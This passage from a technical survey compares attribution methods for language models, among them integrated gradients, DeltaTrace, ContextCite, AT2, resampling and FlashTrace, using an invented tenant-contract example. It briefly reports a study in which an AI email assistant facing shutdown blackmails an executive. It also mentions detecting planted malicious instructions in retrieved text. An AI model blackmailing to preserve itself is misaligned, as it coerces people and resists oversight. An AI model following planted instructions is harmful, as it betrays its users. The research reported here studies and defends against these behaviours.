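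score of xᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + a(x − x′))/∂xᵢ da

Here F is the output to be explained, and a runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The derivative gives the effect on F of a small change in xᵢ, and the integral averages this effect between the baseline and the real input. In a language model, each token enters as an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and the token's score is the sum of the scores for those numbers.

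Averaging gradients along the path addresses a weakness of ordinary gradients, which can be zero at an input even when that input changed the output. For example, suppose a function equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so a method that uses only that gradient would give x no credit. Along the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

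This illustrates completeness, which means that the scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), at least for smooth enough functions. Individual scores can be positive or negative. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) treats completeness as what gives the size and sign of the scores their meaning. Unlike LRP's total, this total is a difference from a baseline, so changing the baseline changes the total that the method divides. If the baseline for the tenant's contract were another contract of the same length with "60" in the same place, the "60" would score zero, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ would be zero.

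For images, a natural baseline is a black picture. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend all-zero embeddings and advise checking that the model's output at the baseline is close to zero. Others have tried the padding token, which fills unused space, or the mask token, which some models learn to replace with a suitable word. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues for the mask, because an untrained padding embedding could lie close to some words and far from others. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) measured the model's output at both baselines. The output was 0.07 with masks and 1.12 with padding for a sequence of 100 tokens. For a single token, the outputs were 1.36 and 1.40, so neither baseline was neutral.

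Ordinary chat models have no good baseline for missing text, because they write from left to right and never learn a token that means "nothing here". *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that such models never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information. The paper's own model is trained to fill in masked tokens, so the mask token gives it a natural baseline.

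Nguyen used zero embeddings to explain OLMoE-1B-7B's short answers to 120 factual questions. This model sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. By absolute value, the model's own earlier tokens received 29 percent of the total score, the question 25 percent and the system prompt 10 percent. The other 36 percent fell on the markers that the chat format adds, much of it on the attention sink at the start. The context's share is 71 percent if these markers count as context, and 55 percent if they are left out of the total.

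Completeness also failed on this model. The choice of subnetworks can change abruptly along the path from the baseline, and gradients do not capture these jumps. With 50 steps, the typical gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change was 121 percent of that change, and with 200 steps it was still 47 percent. Holding the choice of subnetworks fixed reduced the gap at 200 steps to 17 percent. The scores still ranked tokens better than chance in 91 percent of deletion tests, so they were useful for finding influential tokens even where they were too inaccurate to give an exact share.

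### DeltaTrace

These methods were mostly designed to explain one predicted token at a time, whereas an overseer may want to explain a whole answer together with its reasoning. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DELTATRACE*, do this by scoring a stored response twice. In one run the model has the original prompt. In the other, every prompt token under investigation has been replaced by the token that normally marks the end of a text. The response stays the same in both runs, and its score is

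F = sum over response tokens of log p(token | prompt, earlier response tokens)

DeltaTrace divides the difference between the two scores among the replaced tokens. Relative to this replacement, a token with a positive score supported the response, and one with a negative score opposed it.

To divide the difference, DeltaTrace works backwards through the network, using the slopes between the two runs instead of ordinary gradients. In the function above, which levels off at 1, the input moves from 0 to 2 and the output from 0 to 1. The slope between the runs is one half, which accounts for the whole change in output. Where the network multiplies two quantities that both changed, DeltaTrace splits equally between them the part of the change that occurs only because both changed. If an attention weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and the value it multiplies rises from 1 to 4, the product rises by 2.2,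 and DeltaTrace assigns 1.2 to the value and 1.0 to the weight. Each operation preserves the total, so the token scores sum exactly to the measured difference.

On 1,243 examples of retrieval and reasoning, Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with FlashTrace, which traces importance back through a multi-token response. Their deletion tests replace the highest-scoring tokens step by step and measure how quickly the response becomes less probable. Their recovery test measures how much of the annotated evidence appears among the highest-ranked tokens or sentences.

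| Test | DeltaTrace better, Qwen3-8B | DeltaTrace better, Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion, ranking by signed scores | 10 of 13 tasks | 9 of 13 tasks |
| Deletion, also checking the size of positive scores | 11 of 13 tasks | 12 of 13 tasks |
| Recovery of annotated evidence | 11 of 11 tasks | 11 of 11 tasks |

Most of the losses came from tasks in which the model had to look up several keys at once. On the hardest of these, with eight keys, DeltaTrace recovered 14 percent of the evidence on Qwen3-8B and FlashTrace recovered 8 percent. On a set of questions that require combining facts, DeltaTrace found all the supporting facts in 85 percent of cases, FlashTrace in 75 percent, and a version of LRP in 88 percent. The deletion tests probably favour DeltaTrace a little, because they replace tokens with the same end-of-text token that DeltaTrace uses to compute its scores. The recovery test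 doesn't have this problem, but it measures whether a method finds the evidence a correct answer needs, which may differ from the evidence the model used.

DeltaTrace does not by itself divide the score for an answer between the context and the model's own output, because tokens that stay fixed always score zero and the response stays fixed. If an analyst replaces only the contract and the tenant's messages, the context gets the entire score, however much the model relied on its own words. To split the score, she would also have to replace the first reply.

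### One answer, two verdicts

Suppose the tenant's model again answers "30 days". A signed method takes the difference between the log-probability of that answer and its log-probability in a baseline without the contract, her questions or the first reply, and divides that difference among the three. The scores below are invented.

| Earlier text | Side | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Payment clause, which mentions 30 days | Context | +3.0 |
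| The tenant's questions | Context | +1.2 |
| Notice clause, which mentions 60 days | Context | −3.7 |
| "30 days" in the first reply | Own prior output | +1.8 |
| "But do check your contract" in the first reply | Own prior output | −0.3 |
| **Total** | | **+2.0** |

A positive-only share drops the negative scores, so the context has 4.2 of the remaining 6.0, or 70 percent, and the answer seems to rest mainly on what the tenant supplied. A net share keeps the signs, so the context has 3.0 + 1.2 − 3.7 = 0.5 of the total of 2.0, or 25 percent, and the answer seems to rest mainly on the model's first reply. A share based on absolute values, like Nguyen's, gives the context 7.9 out of 10.0, or 79 percent.

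The positive-only share reasonably measures where the support for "30" came from, and most of it came from the payment clause and the questions. The net share measures the overall push from each side, and the contract's two clauses nearly cancel. Neither share shows that the notice clause counted strongly against "30" but was outweighed. An overseer would most want to know this, and she needs the notice clause's own score of −3.7 to see it.

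If the notice clause scored −4.7, the net share would be −50 percent for the context and 150 percent for the model's own output. At −5.7, the scores would sum to zero and the net share would be undefined. The positive-only share ignores negative scores, so the context's share would stay at 70 percent in both cases, and even if the contract had no notice clause. But the positive-only share depends on how finely the analyst divides the text. If she adds up the scores for the whole contract and for the whole first reply before dropping negatives, the contract's total of −0.7 is dropped, leaving 1.2 for the questions and 1.5 for the reply. The context's share is then 44 percent. The net share is the same with either division.

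The shares also depend on which output is measured. A token's log-probability falls when a competing token's logit rises, so the notice clause can lower the score of "30" just by making "60" more likely. The logit of "30" does not include this competition. If the notice clause had no effect on that logit and the other scores stayed the same, the net context share would rise from 25 to 74 percent. The choice of output also affects results in real models. In Nguyen's experiment, switching from the logit to the log-probability of the same token reordered the prompt tokens substantially, with a rank correlation of only 0.57 between the two orderings.

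### What "70 percent context" means

The same figure makes a different statement under each method.

| Method | What "70 percent context" means |
|---|---|
| LRP, as Voita and colleagues used it | 70 percent of the top word's logit traces back to the source when each neuron passes relevance only to inputs that pushed it up |
| ALTI+ | 70 percent of the mixture in the last hidden state traces back to the source, whatever word the model then writes |
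| Integrated gradients, net | The context accounts for 70 percent of the change in the chosen score between the baseline and the real input |
| Integrated gradients, ignoring signs | The context has 70 percent of the total size of all scores, supporting and opposing |
| DeltaTrace, with earlier replies also replaced | The context accounts for 70 percent of the response's change in log-probability when all the replaced text is restored |

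No formula converts one of these figures into another. LRP with α = 1 and ALTI+ discard opposing contributions inside the network, so an analyst cannot recover a net share from their final scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, concludes that none is free of assumptions and recommends that researchers report the choices behind a score, such as the baseline and how the method represents missing input. It also cites an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

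Two methods can agree on the baseline and the total but disagree about the shares. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. Both numbers are 0 in the baseline, and they are 1 and 3 in the input, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients assigns the whole rise to the first number because it is the smaller one all along the path from baseline to input. The Shapley–Shubik method switches the numbers on one at a time and averages over both orders, which gives each number half. If the first number stood for the context and the second for the model's own words, the context share would be 100 percent by one method and 50 percent by the other. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the methods somewhat subjective.

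Figures from one method can still be compared if everything else stays the same, which is why Voita and colleagues used sentences of equal length. To find out whether the second "30 days" relied on the contract less than the first did, an analyst would need to use the same model, score, baseline and treatment of negative scores for both answers. Even then, the contract's share could fall simply because the second input also includes the first reply, so the credit is divided among more text.

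## What changes when one side is removed

An analyst can test the contract's influence more directly by deleting it and checking how the probability of the same answer changes. The test needs the model's output probabilities but no attention weights, gradients or rules for dividing relevance. It is also close to what people usually mean by influence. The result is hard to interpret, however, because the effect of removing one piece of text depends on what other text remains.

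### The removal effect

For an answer y and a piece of text s, the removal effect is

log p(y | all the text) − log p(y | all the text except s)

or the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. If "30 days" has a probability of 0.8 with the first reply in the input and 0.2 without it, the reply's removal effect is log 4, or about 1.4. As with DeltaTrace, a positive effect means support, and the analyst scores the old answer again without having the model write a new one.

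Log-probabilities barely change when the model is almost certain. A rise in an answer's probability from 98.2 to 98.9 percent adds only 0.007 to its log-probability, but it adds 0.5 to the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two answers. Log-odds are therefore more useful for comparing "30 days" with "60 days".

The simplest procedure, called leave-one-out, deletes each piece of text in turn and puts it back before deleting the next.

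### ContextCite

ContextCite deletes many pieces at once. Cohen-Wang and colleagues designed it to work as follows:

1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Keep each sentence with a probability of one half and delete the rest.
3. Compute the probability of the original statement given what is left, and convert it to log-odds (here, the statement against everything else the model could have written).
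4. Repeat with new random selections, at least 32 times in their tests.
5. Fit a linear equation to the results: log-odds ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d.

In the equation, each v is 1 if that sentence stayed in and 0 if it was deleted, and each weight w becomes the sentence's score. The equation is a surrogate model, a simple stand-in for the language model. ContextCite fits it with LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets many to exactly zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. With 32 random deletions, ContextCite identified two sentences as mainly responsible, and deleting both had about the same effect as deleting each one alone and adding the two effects. In theory, the number of deletions needed grows in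 proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured the quality of the sentence scores in two ways. The top-k log-probability drop is how much the statement's log-probability falls after the k highest-scoring sentences are deleted. The linear datamodeling score also tests the other sentences. It takes new random selections of sentences, predicts the effect of each selection by adding up the scores of the sentences left in, and computes the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities. Both measures use the effect of deletion as the truth, so neither can reveal a weakness of deletion itself.

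ContextCite with 32 deletions matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients, average attention and semantic similarity on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. Average attention came close with Llama-3-8B but did poorly with Phi-3-mini. ContextCite also ranked a planted malicious instruction as the most influential source in more than 95 percent of cases, although some of these test sets had only about 20 examples.

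ContextCite attributes statements only to sources in the context. When it attributes a statement partway through an answer, it keeps the earlier part of the answer fixed in every run. It therefore measures the context's direct influence on the statement and does not score the model's own earlier words.

### AT2

The detector in Lookback Lens learned how to weight attention heads from labels of factual and hallucinated text. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead learned the weights from removal effects. In their method, AT2, the score of a source is

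sum over heads of (head's coefficient × attention from the statement to the source)

and training adjusts the coefficients until the scores predict what happens when random sources disappear. The researchers used 2,000 training examples with 32 random removals each, or about 64,000 runs of the model. To remove a source, they blocked every head from attending to it.

This work is done only once per model. After that, AT2 can score a new answer in less than half the time of one ordinary run, even if it must recompute the attention weights. It did about as well as fitting a separate surrogate to each answer with many removals, and consistently better than averaging attention over all the heads. Coefficients learned on general instruction data worked nearly as well as those learned on the task itself. Attention weights can therefore predict the effects of removals, if removals are used to set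 how much each head counts.

AT2 can score the model's own earlier tokens, but only when the analyst includes them among the sources. In the tests of "context attribution", the sources were parts of the supplied documents. In the tests of "thought attribution", they were parts of the model's reasoning trace and any context provided. The thought attribution tests used one model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, on questions about reading passages and about global opinions. They measured how well the scores predicted the effects of removing sources, not how the total score was divided between the context and the reasoning. An analyst could also apply AT2 to the tenant's chat, since the definition allows earlier replies as sources, but the tests did not cover that case.

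### Changing the model's own words

Researchers have intervened on a model's own output in several ways, and each makes a different comparison. Deletion, which Huang and colleagues used, compares the conversation with one in which the model's reply is missing. A neutral placeholder compares it with one in which the model replied but said nothing of substance. A forced alternative compares two replies with different content. In *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026), for example, the model's first answer is either "Yes" or "No", and the measure is

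log-odds of Yes to the second question after "Yes" − the same log-odds after "No"

The two conversations differ in only one token, so any difference in the result must come from that token. The equivalent in the tenant's chat would be changing "30" to "60" in the first reply. This would probably change the second answer more than deletion would, because it removes support for 30 and adds support for 60.

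Replacing a model's earlier replies with a placeholder can itself affect accuracy. Suresh, Sonale and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Conversation*, gave models a video and then clues to a question about it, one per turn. Deleting the earlier replies raised Kimi-VL-A3B's accuracy from 20.8 to 27.1 percent, but replacing each of them with "Noted." lowered it to 7.9 percent. The two methods therefore suggest opposite conclusions about whether Kimi-VL's earlier replies helped it. The same placeholder helped four of the six models tested.

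Length could also confound the result, because "Acknowledged." is much shorter than a normal reply. Li and colleagues checked this by repeating the word until the text was as long as the original reply, and the effect on performance was almost identical.

### Resampling a sentence

A reasoning trace can run to more than a hundred sentences, and deleting one from the middle leaves all the later sentences that built on it. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, instead let the model write the rest again. They took a sentence from a trace and generated 100 rollouts that continued after it. They also generated 100 rollouts from just before it, so that the model had to write something in its place. If the replacement meant much the same as the original, they left that rollout out of the comparison. The sentence's importance is then

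KL(final answers after a different sentence ‖ final answers after the original sentence)

where KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. Because everything after the sentence can change, this measures its total effect, including effects that pass through later sentences.

Bogdan and colleagues applied this and two other methods to DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B. They chose ten hard mathematics problems that the model solved between a quarter and three-quarters of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem. The traces averaged 144 sentences.

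| Method | What it measures | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Change in the final answers when the model writes a different sentence and continues | Sentences that make a plan, express doubt or backtrack matter more than those that recall facts or calculate |
| Receiver heads | Attention from later sentences, in heads that concentrate on a few earlier ones | Planning, doubt and self-checking get the most attention, and calculation gets very little |
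| Attention suppression | Change in later tokens' probabilities when no head can attend to the sentence | Links between particular sentences, such as a wrong proposal and its later correction |

One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 needs only three bits. The rollouts became less and less accurate until the thirteenth sentence, when the model decided to convert the number to decimal and accuracy rose sharply. The later calculations produced the correct answer of 19, but they were largely predictable once the model had chosen that plan. This explains why cutting a trace short and forcing an answer can make calculations look more important than plans.

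The three methods agreed only modestly. The rank correlation with resampling averaged 0.22 for receiver-head attention and 0.20 for attention suppression, rising to 0.34 for suppression when sentences were fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues regard the suppression figures as substantial, because resampling is noisy and because suppression is meant to measure direct effects while resampling measures total effects. That is a fair defence, but it also means that one method cannot replace another when judging a single sentence. The researchers also warn that a sentence's position affects its receiver-head score, and that the results come from an early study of a few problems.

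Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, examined whether handwritten edits give the same results as resampling. In their main scenario, an AI model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The researchers inserted sentences into the model's reasoning that might discourage it from blackmailing him, such as expressions of doubt. Handwritten sentences, sentences from other models and sentences from the same model's other reasoning traces mostly had effects near zero. Resampled sentences, which the model itself produced at that point and which had the intended meaning, had much larger effects, and for some target sentences they eliminated blackmail. The model often ignored or soon overrode inserted sentences that did not fit. When an experiment edits the model's reasoning by hand and finds no effect, the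 reason may therefore be only that the edit did not fit the surrounding reasoning.

They also found that the model often wrote a removed idea again a few sentences later. They defined an idea's resilience as the number of removals needed to keep it out, and remeasured importance using only rollouts in which the idea never returned. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four removals and had almost no effect on the decision to blackmail. Planning statements were harder to remove and had larger effects. In the tenant's case, deleting "30 days" from the model's reasoning might change nothing because the model misreads the payment clause again.

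Resampling applies only to text the model wrote. The model can write another version of its first reply, but it cannot supply a natural replacement for the tenant's contract. If an analyst deletes the contract but resamples the reply, she compares the contract with no contract and the reply with a typical alternative reply. Because these baselines differ, she should not combine the two effects into a context share.

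### When the contract and the reply disagree

To measure how much an answer depends on the contract and how much on the first reply, an analyst can remove each one separately and then both together, leaving the tenant's questions in place. In this invented example, the model's second answer is again "30 days", and the only alternative is "60 days".

| Text left in the input | Log-odds of "30 days" | Probability of "30 days" |
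|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 50% |
| Contract only | −3 | 5% |
| First reply only | +4 | 98% |
| Both | +0.5 | 62% |

Removing the contract raises the log-odds from 0.5 to 4, so the contract's removal effect is −3.5. Removing the reply lowers them from 0.5 to −3, so the reply's effect is +3.5. These effects add up to zero, although the two sources together move the log-odds by 0.5. Adding each source alone, starting from neither, gives effects of −3 and +4, which add up to 1 and so don't match 0.5 either.

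The Shapley value averages a source's effect over every order of adding the sources, as the Shapley–Shubik method did earlier. Here there are two orders:

contract: ½ × [(−3 − 0) + (0.5 − 4)] = −3.25

first reply: ½ × [(4 − 0) + (0.5 − (−3))] = +3.75

These add up to exactly 0.5. The contract affected the answer, but the model's earlier mistake affected it slightly more. A net share would again hide this, because the context's share would be −3.25/0.5, or −650 percent.

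ContextCite would give the same split if the analyst treated the contract and the reply as its two sources, included all four cases equally often and fitted the equation without the LASSO penalty. Each source's weight would then be the average of its effect when the other is present and its effect when the other is removed, which for two sources is the Shapley value.

### When they agree

Now suppose the first reply was correct and the model says "60 days" both times. The log-odds of "60 days" are 0 with neither source, 4 with the contract alone, 4 with the reply alone and 4.5 with both. Removing either source lowers the log-odds by only 0.5, so by leave-one-out the answer hardly depends on either. Yet either source alone raises the probability of "60 days" from 50 to 98 percent. The sources are redundant, meaning that each makes the other almost unnecessary.

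A removal effect of 0.5 for the contract can also arise in quite different ways.

| Situation | Neither | Contract only | Reply only | Both | Contract's removal effect | Contract's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either source is enough | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| The model largely neglects the contract | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The model already favours "60 days" from training | 3.5 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

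An overseer who sees only the removal effect cannot tell a model that read the contract from one that barely used it. The contract-only run separates the top two rows, and the run with neither source identifies the third. When Trinh and colleagues adapted leave-one-out for the test described earlier, they had to assume that a low score meant knowledge from training. They added up the positive removal effects and labelled a passage as knowledge from training if its share of the total was below average. Two passages that repeat each other could both get that label even if the model didn't already know their content.

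Redundancy is normal in conversations, because a good reply repeats what the document said, but it can also hide an attack. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about a television series' release date. One retrieved passage states the date, and another contains a planted instruction to output the same date. Removing only one of them has little effect, so leave-one-out may miss both.

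Testing each passage alone can miss what passages contribute together. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one passage says that Alice is taller than Bob, another says that Bob is taller than Charlie, and the model concludes that Alice is taller than Charlie. Neither passage alone makes that conclusion likely. Shapley values address both this problem and leave-one-out's undercounting of redundant passages, because they include cases with and without the other text. Leave-one-out can also undercount contributions when there is no redundancy. In one case from *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the reference values for three cooperating agents were 3, 11 and 0, while leave-one-out gave 0, 8 and 0.

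Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, argue that sharing credit among repeated texts can give the false impression that several independent sources supported an answer. Their score, RISE, counts only the information that a piece of text adds once the rest is known. This prevents someone from inflating a source's importance by pasting it in repeatedly. But by their own result, two exact copies both score zero, even if the model relied entirely on their content. This conflicts with their claim that adding redundant text leaves the original text's scores unchanged, since adding a copy reduces the original's score to zero. It also conflicts with their opening example, in which one person gives directions, a second repeats them, and the first should get most of the credit. For the tenant's question, RISE would measure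 what only the contract contributed, which is reasonable to measure but differs from how much the model used the contract.

Even with random deletion, ContextCite's linear equation may fail when many sources contain the same information, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the notice period appears in five places, and any one of them raises the log-odds of "60 days" from 0 to 4. A given copy matters only when the other four are missing, which happens in one of every 16 random selections. ContextCite without its penalty would therefore give each copy a weight of 4/16, or 0.25. The Shapley value of each copy is 4/5, or 0.8, and the effect of removing one copy alone is zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared their fit with one designed to estimate Shapley values, and theirs was better at finding influential sentences, particularly with few deletions. But that test was designed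 to measure how well a method finds the sentences whose deletion matters most, not how fairly it divides credit among copies.

An analyst could instead treat all five copies as one source and delete them together. She would then have to decide what to do with copies in the model's own replies, which belong to the other side. The even Shapley split in the example, 2.25 each, has the same problem because it gives half the credit to the model's reply even if the model got its "60" from the contract.

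### Inputs that nobody would write

Deletion can change the meaning of the text that remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "he" refers to John instead of Charlie. In the tenant's chat, deleting the first reply puts two of her messages in a row and leaves "Are you sure?" with nothing to refer to. If the model's answer then changes, the cause may be this broken exchange rather than the loss of the "30".

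Deleting text also moves everything after it to an earlier position. To separate the two effects, Suresh and colleagues hid the earlier replies while keeping the remaining text at its original positions. Accuracy rose by 2.2 to 12.6 points across five models, about as much as with ordinary deletion, so the shift in position could not explain the whole effect. But hiding text from attention leaves gaps that the model would not normally encounter. Bogdan and colleagues list this as a limitation of attention suppression, and it also applies to AT2's training.

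Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid the gap. Their removal effect has the same form as the one above, but the second probability is an average over every token that could have stood in the same place:

sum over possible tokens of p(answer | prompt with that token) × p(that token | rest of the prompt)

The average then gives the most weight to plausible inputs. But redundancy causes even more trouble here. If the contract's "60" is missing but the first reply quotes it, the model will probably assign "60" the highest probability for the gap. The average will then be close to the original probability, and the contract's "60" will seem to have had almost no effect.

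### What removal costs

Measuring how much an answer depends on the whole contract and how much on the whole first reply takes only four runs of the model, however many sentences each text contains. Measuring the effect of smaller pieces of either text takes more runs.

| Method | Work required |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out with n pieces | n runs, plus one with everything in place |
| Exact Shapley values with n pieces | 2ⁿ runs, or more than a million for 20 sentences |
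| ContextCite | 32 runs or more for each answer |
| AT2 | About 64,000 runs once, then less than one for each answer |
| Resampling, as in *Thought Anchors* | 100 new continuations for each sentence, or about 14,400 for a trace of average length |

ContextCite can do its runs in parallel, and one set is enough to score every statement in an answer. Macar and colleagues consider resampling better suited to later analysis than to real-time monitoring.

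Wang and colleagues reduce the computation needed for Shapley values by searching in stages. To find the K most important texts, TracLLM divides the context into 2K groups, estimates each group's contribution, then repeatedly keeps the best K groups and halves them until every remaining group is a single text. To estimate a contribution, it averages only the largest increases a text produces, for instance the top fifth. This should help with redundant texts, which matter only when their copies are absent. In one test, TracLLM found 89 percent of the texts an attacker had planted.

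Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, proved that leave-one-out does not always need n runs. Their method suppresses attention to many tokens by random amounts and uses derivatives to work out the effect of each. To estimate every removal effect to within an error proportional to ε, it needs on the order of

√log(1/ε) / ε

evaluations, however long the prompt is, and no method of the same general kind can do better by more than a constant factor. Each evaluation costs more than an ordinary run because of the derivatives. The guarantee also requires the model to be stable, which roughly means that the combined effects of suppressing several tokens shrink quickly as the number of tokens grows. Liaw and colleagues found behaviour consistent with this in Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, on a small retrieval task. But even an exact calculation of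 every leave-one-out effect would still give a low score to a contract that the first reply had quoted correctly.

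## User evidence that reaches the answer through the model's own text

When a model writes down the contract's 60 days in its reasoning trace and then answers from that note, a direct split attributes the information to the note, even though it came from the tenant. To correct this, an analyst has to follow the information through the text the model wrote in between.

The contract can affect the answer by changing the model's intermediate text, which is its mediated influence. Its direct influence is the effect it has while that text stays fixed, including anything that Xiang's relay carries through the text's hidden states. Most of the methods described so far measure direct influence, because they score a stored answer with the intermediate text in place.

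### Separating the two routes

To measure both routes, an analyst needs a note that the model wrote with the contract and one that it wrote without it. She can then pair each note with an input that includes the contract and with one that doesn't. The figures below are invented.

| Contract in the input | Note in the input | Log-odds of "60 days" over "30 days" |
|---|---|---|
| No | Written without the contract: "Thirty days is usual" | −2 |
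| Yes | Written without the contract | −0.5 |
| No | Written with the contract: "The notice clause gives 60 days" | 3 |
| Yes | Written with the contract | 4 |

The contract's total effect is 6, the difference between the last row and the first. If the analyst removes the contract but keeps the note that the model wrote from it, the log-odds fall from 4 to 3, so the direct influence is 1. If she then swaps in the other note, they fall from 3 to −2, so the influence through the model's own words is 5, or five-sixths of the total. If she swaps the note before removing the contract, the mediated influence is 4.5 and the direct influence is 1.5. The split depends on the order because the contract and the note are partly redundant.

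*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses causal mediation analysis to study hints that push a model towards a particular answer, separating a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the model's reasoning. When the hint appeared to come from a professor, the effect through the reasoning was clearly different from zero for Llama-3.3-70B on two sets of questions and for Qwen-3-32B on one of them. In several cases it was larger than the direct effect. Hints in metadata mostly acted directly, while hints marked with black squares generally acted more through the reasoning.

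With the metadata hints, Qwen-3-32B's mediated effect was negative, meaning that its reasoning weakened the hint's effect on the answer. The direct route can then account for more than 100 percent of the total effect, as with a net context share.

A misleading cue in the question can influence a model's answer through its reasoning even when the reasoning doesn't mention the cue. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) examines 40 reasoning traces in which a model gave the answer the cue suggested without mentioning the cue. The researchers cut each trace at every fourth sentence, added the text before each cut to the same question with the cue removed, and sampled 30 answers from each cut. Any remaining shift towards the cue's answer therefore had to come through the text the model had written. Comparing the cuts shows where in the trace the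 influence builds up.

An analyst may also want to know which steps in the reasoning carried the influence. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) divides a single trace into units and estimates how much each unit affects the log-probability of later ones. The number of model runs grows in proportion to the number of units, so a long trace or conversation takes a lot of compute. Other researchers therefore trace attribution scores backwards through text the model has already written.

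### FlashTrace

In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the attribution for a model's final answer goes to its own reasoning. They gave Qwen3-8B a task that required following a chain of variable assignments scattered through unrelated text. The reasoning tokens received about 80 percent of the attribution, and over 90 percent as the reasoning grew longer. The researchers also measured the recovery rate, the fraction of the relevant input tokens that rank among the top 10 percent of input tokens by attribution. It fell from 26 percent when the model answered directly to below 10 percent when it reasoned first. A random ranking would recover about 10 percent, so when the model reasoned first, attribution was no better than chance at finding the evidence.

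That pilot study used only one example, so its percentages illustrate the problem but don't show how large it usually is. Pan and colleagues' main tests are better evidence that the problem is widespread. They used 100 correctly answered examples for most tasks, and on variable tracking the existing methods recovered between 1 and 25 percent of the relevant tokens.

Their own method, FlashTrace, uses the same measure of closeness between vectors as ALTI+, but explains a whole span of tokens at once. An earlier token's value vector is the same whichever later token attends to it, and only the attention weight differs. FlashTrace can therefore add up the weights before it does the expensive work on the vectors:

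contribution of token j to the span = vector of j × (sum of the attention weights that the span's tokens put on j)

If three tokens of an answer put weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 on the "60" in the contract, FlashTrace multiplies the vector for "60" once, by the total weight of 0.6. It then compares the result with the sum of the three answer tokens' own vectors. For a span of 5,000 tokens, this took under 20 seconds, while the fastest competing method took over 38 minutes. Vectors that point in opposite directions could cancel in the sum, though Pan and colleagues did not find that this harmed their results.

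Attributing a span quickly makes it practical to attribute the reasoning as well as the answer. The first pass divides the credit for the answer between the input and the reasoning. The next pass, or hop, takes the reasoning as its target, with each reasoning token weighted by the credit it has just received. If ρ is the fraction of credit that a pass leaves on the reasoning, the input's final score is

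input's share in the first pass + ρ₀ × input's share in hop 1 + ρ₀ρ₁ × input's share in hop 2 + …

FlashTrace stops after one hop by default. With this setting, it recovered 51 to 76 percent of the relevant tokens in the variable-tracking tests. When the evidence was more scattered and the model had to look up eight separate items, FlashTrace recovered 7.5 percent, no better than chance. Liang and colleagues later reported that DeltaTrace beat FlashTrace by about 6 to 24 percentage points at finding facts planted in long texts.

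In FlashTrace's deletion tests, a lower score is better because it means removing the top-ranked input tokens made the response improbable sooner. On MoreHopQA, a set of multi-step questions, FlashTrace scored 0.128 and the best competing method scored 0.146. On math problems, the scores were 0.348 and 0.354. Pan and colleagues also varied the number of hops on MoreHopQA.

| Hops after the first pass | Deletion score | Deletion score that also checks the size of the attributions |
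|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.127 | 0.209 |
| 1 | 0.128 | 0.205 |
| 2 | 0.130 | 0.206 |
| 3 | 0.133 | 0.209 |

They write that the first hop significantly improves faithfulness, but these figures show almost no change. The test uses only the order and relative size of the input tokens' scores, which partly explains why. A hop can move most of the credit from the model's note to the contract without changing which clause of the contract ranks highest. Deletion tests can therefore support a ranking of the tenant's clauses, but they can't show whether the contract should get 10 percent of the credit or 73 percent.

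Pan and colleagues say their scores measure how much of a token's information passes into the target, not the token's direct causal effect. They recommend treating the results as a rough guide to where the information comes from when many tokens each contribute a little, or when formatting tokens are scored too highly.

### Tokengeist

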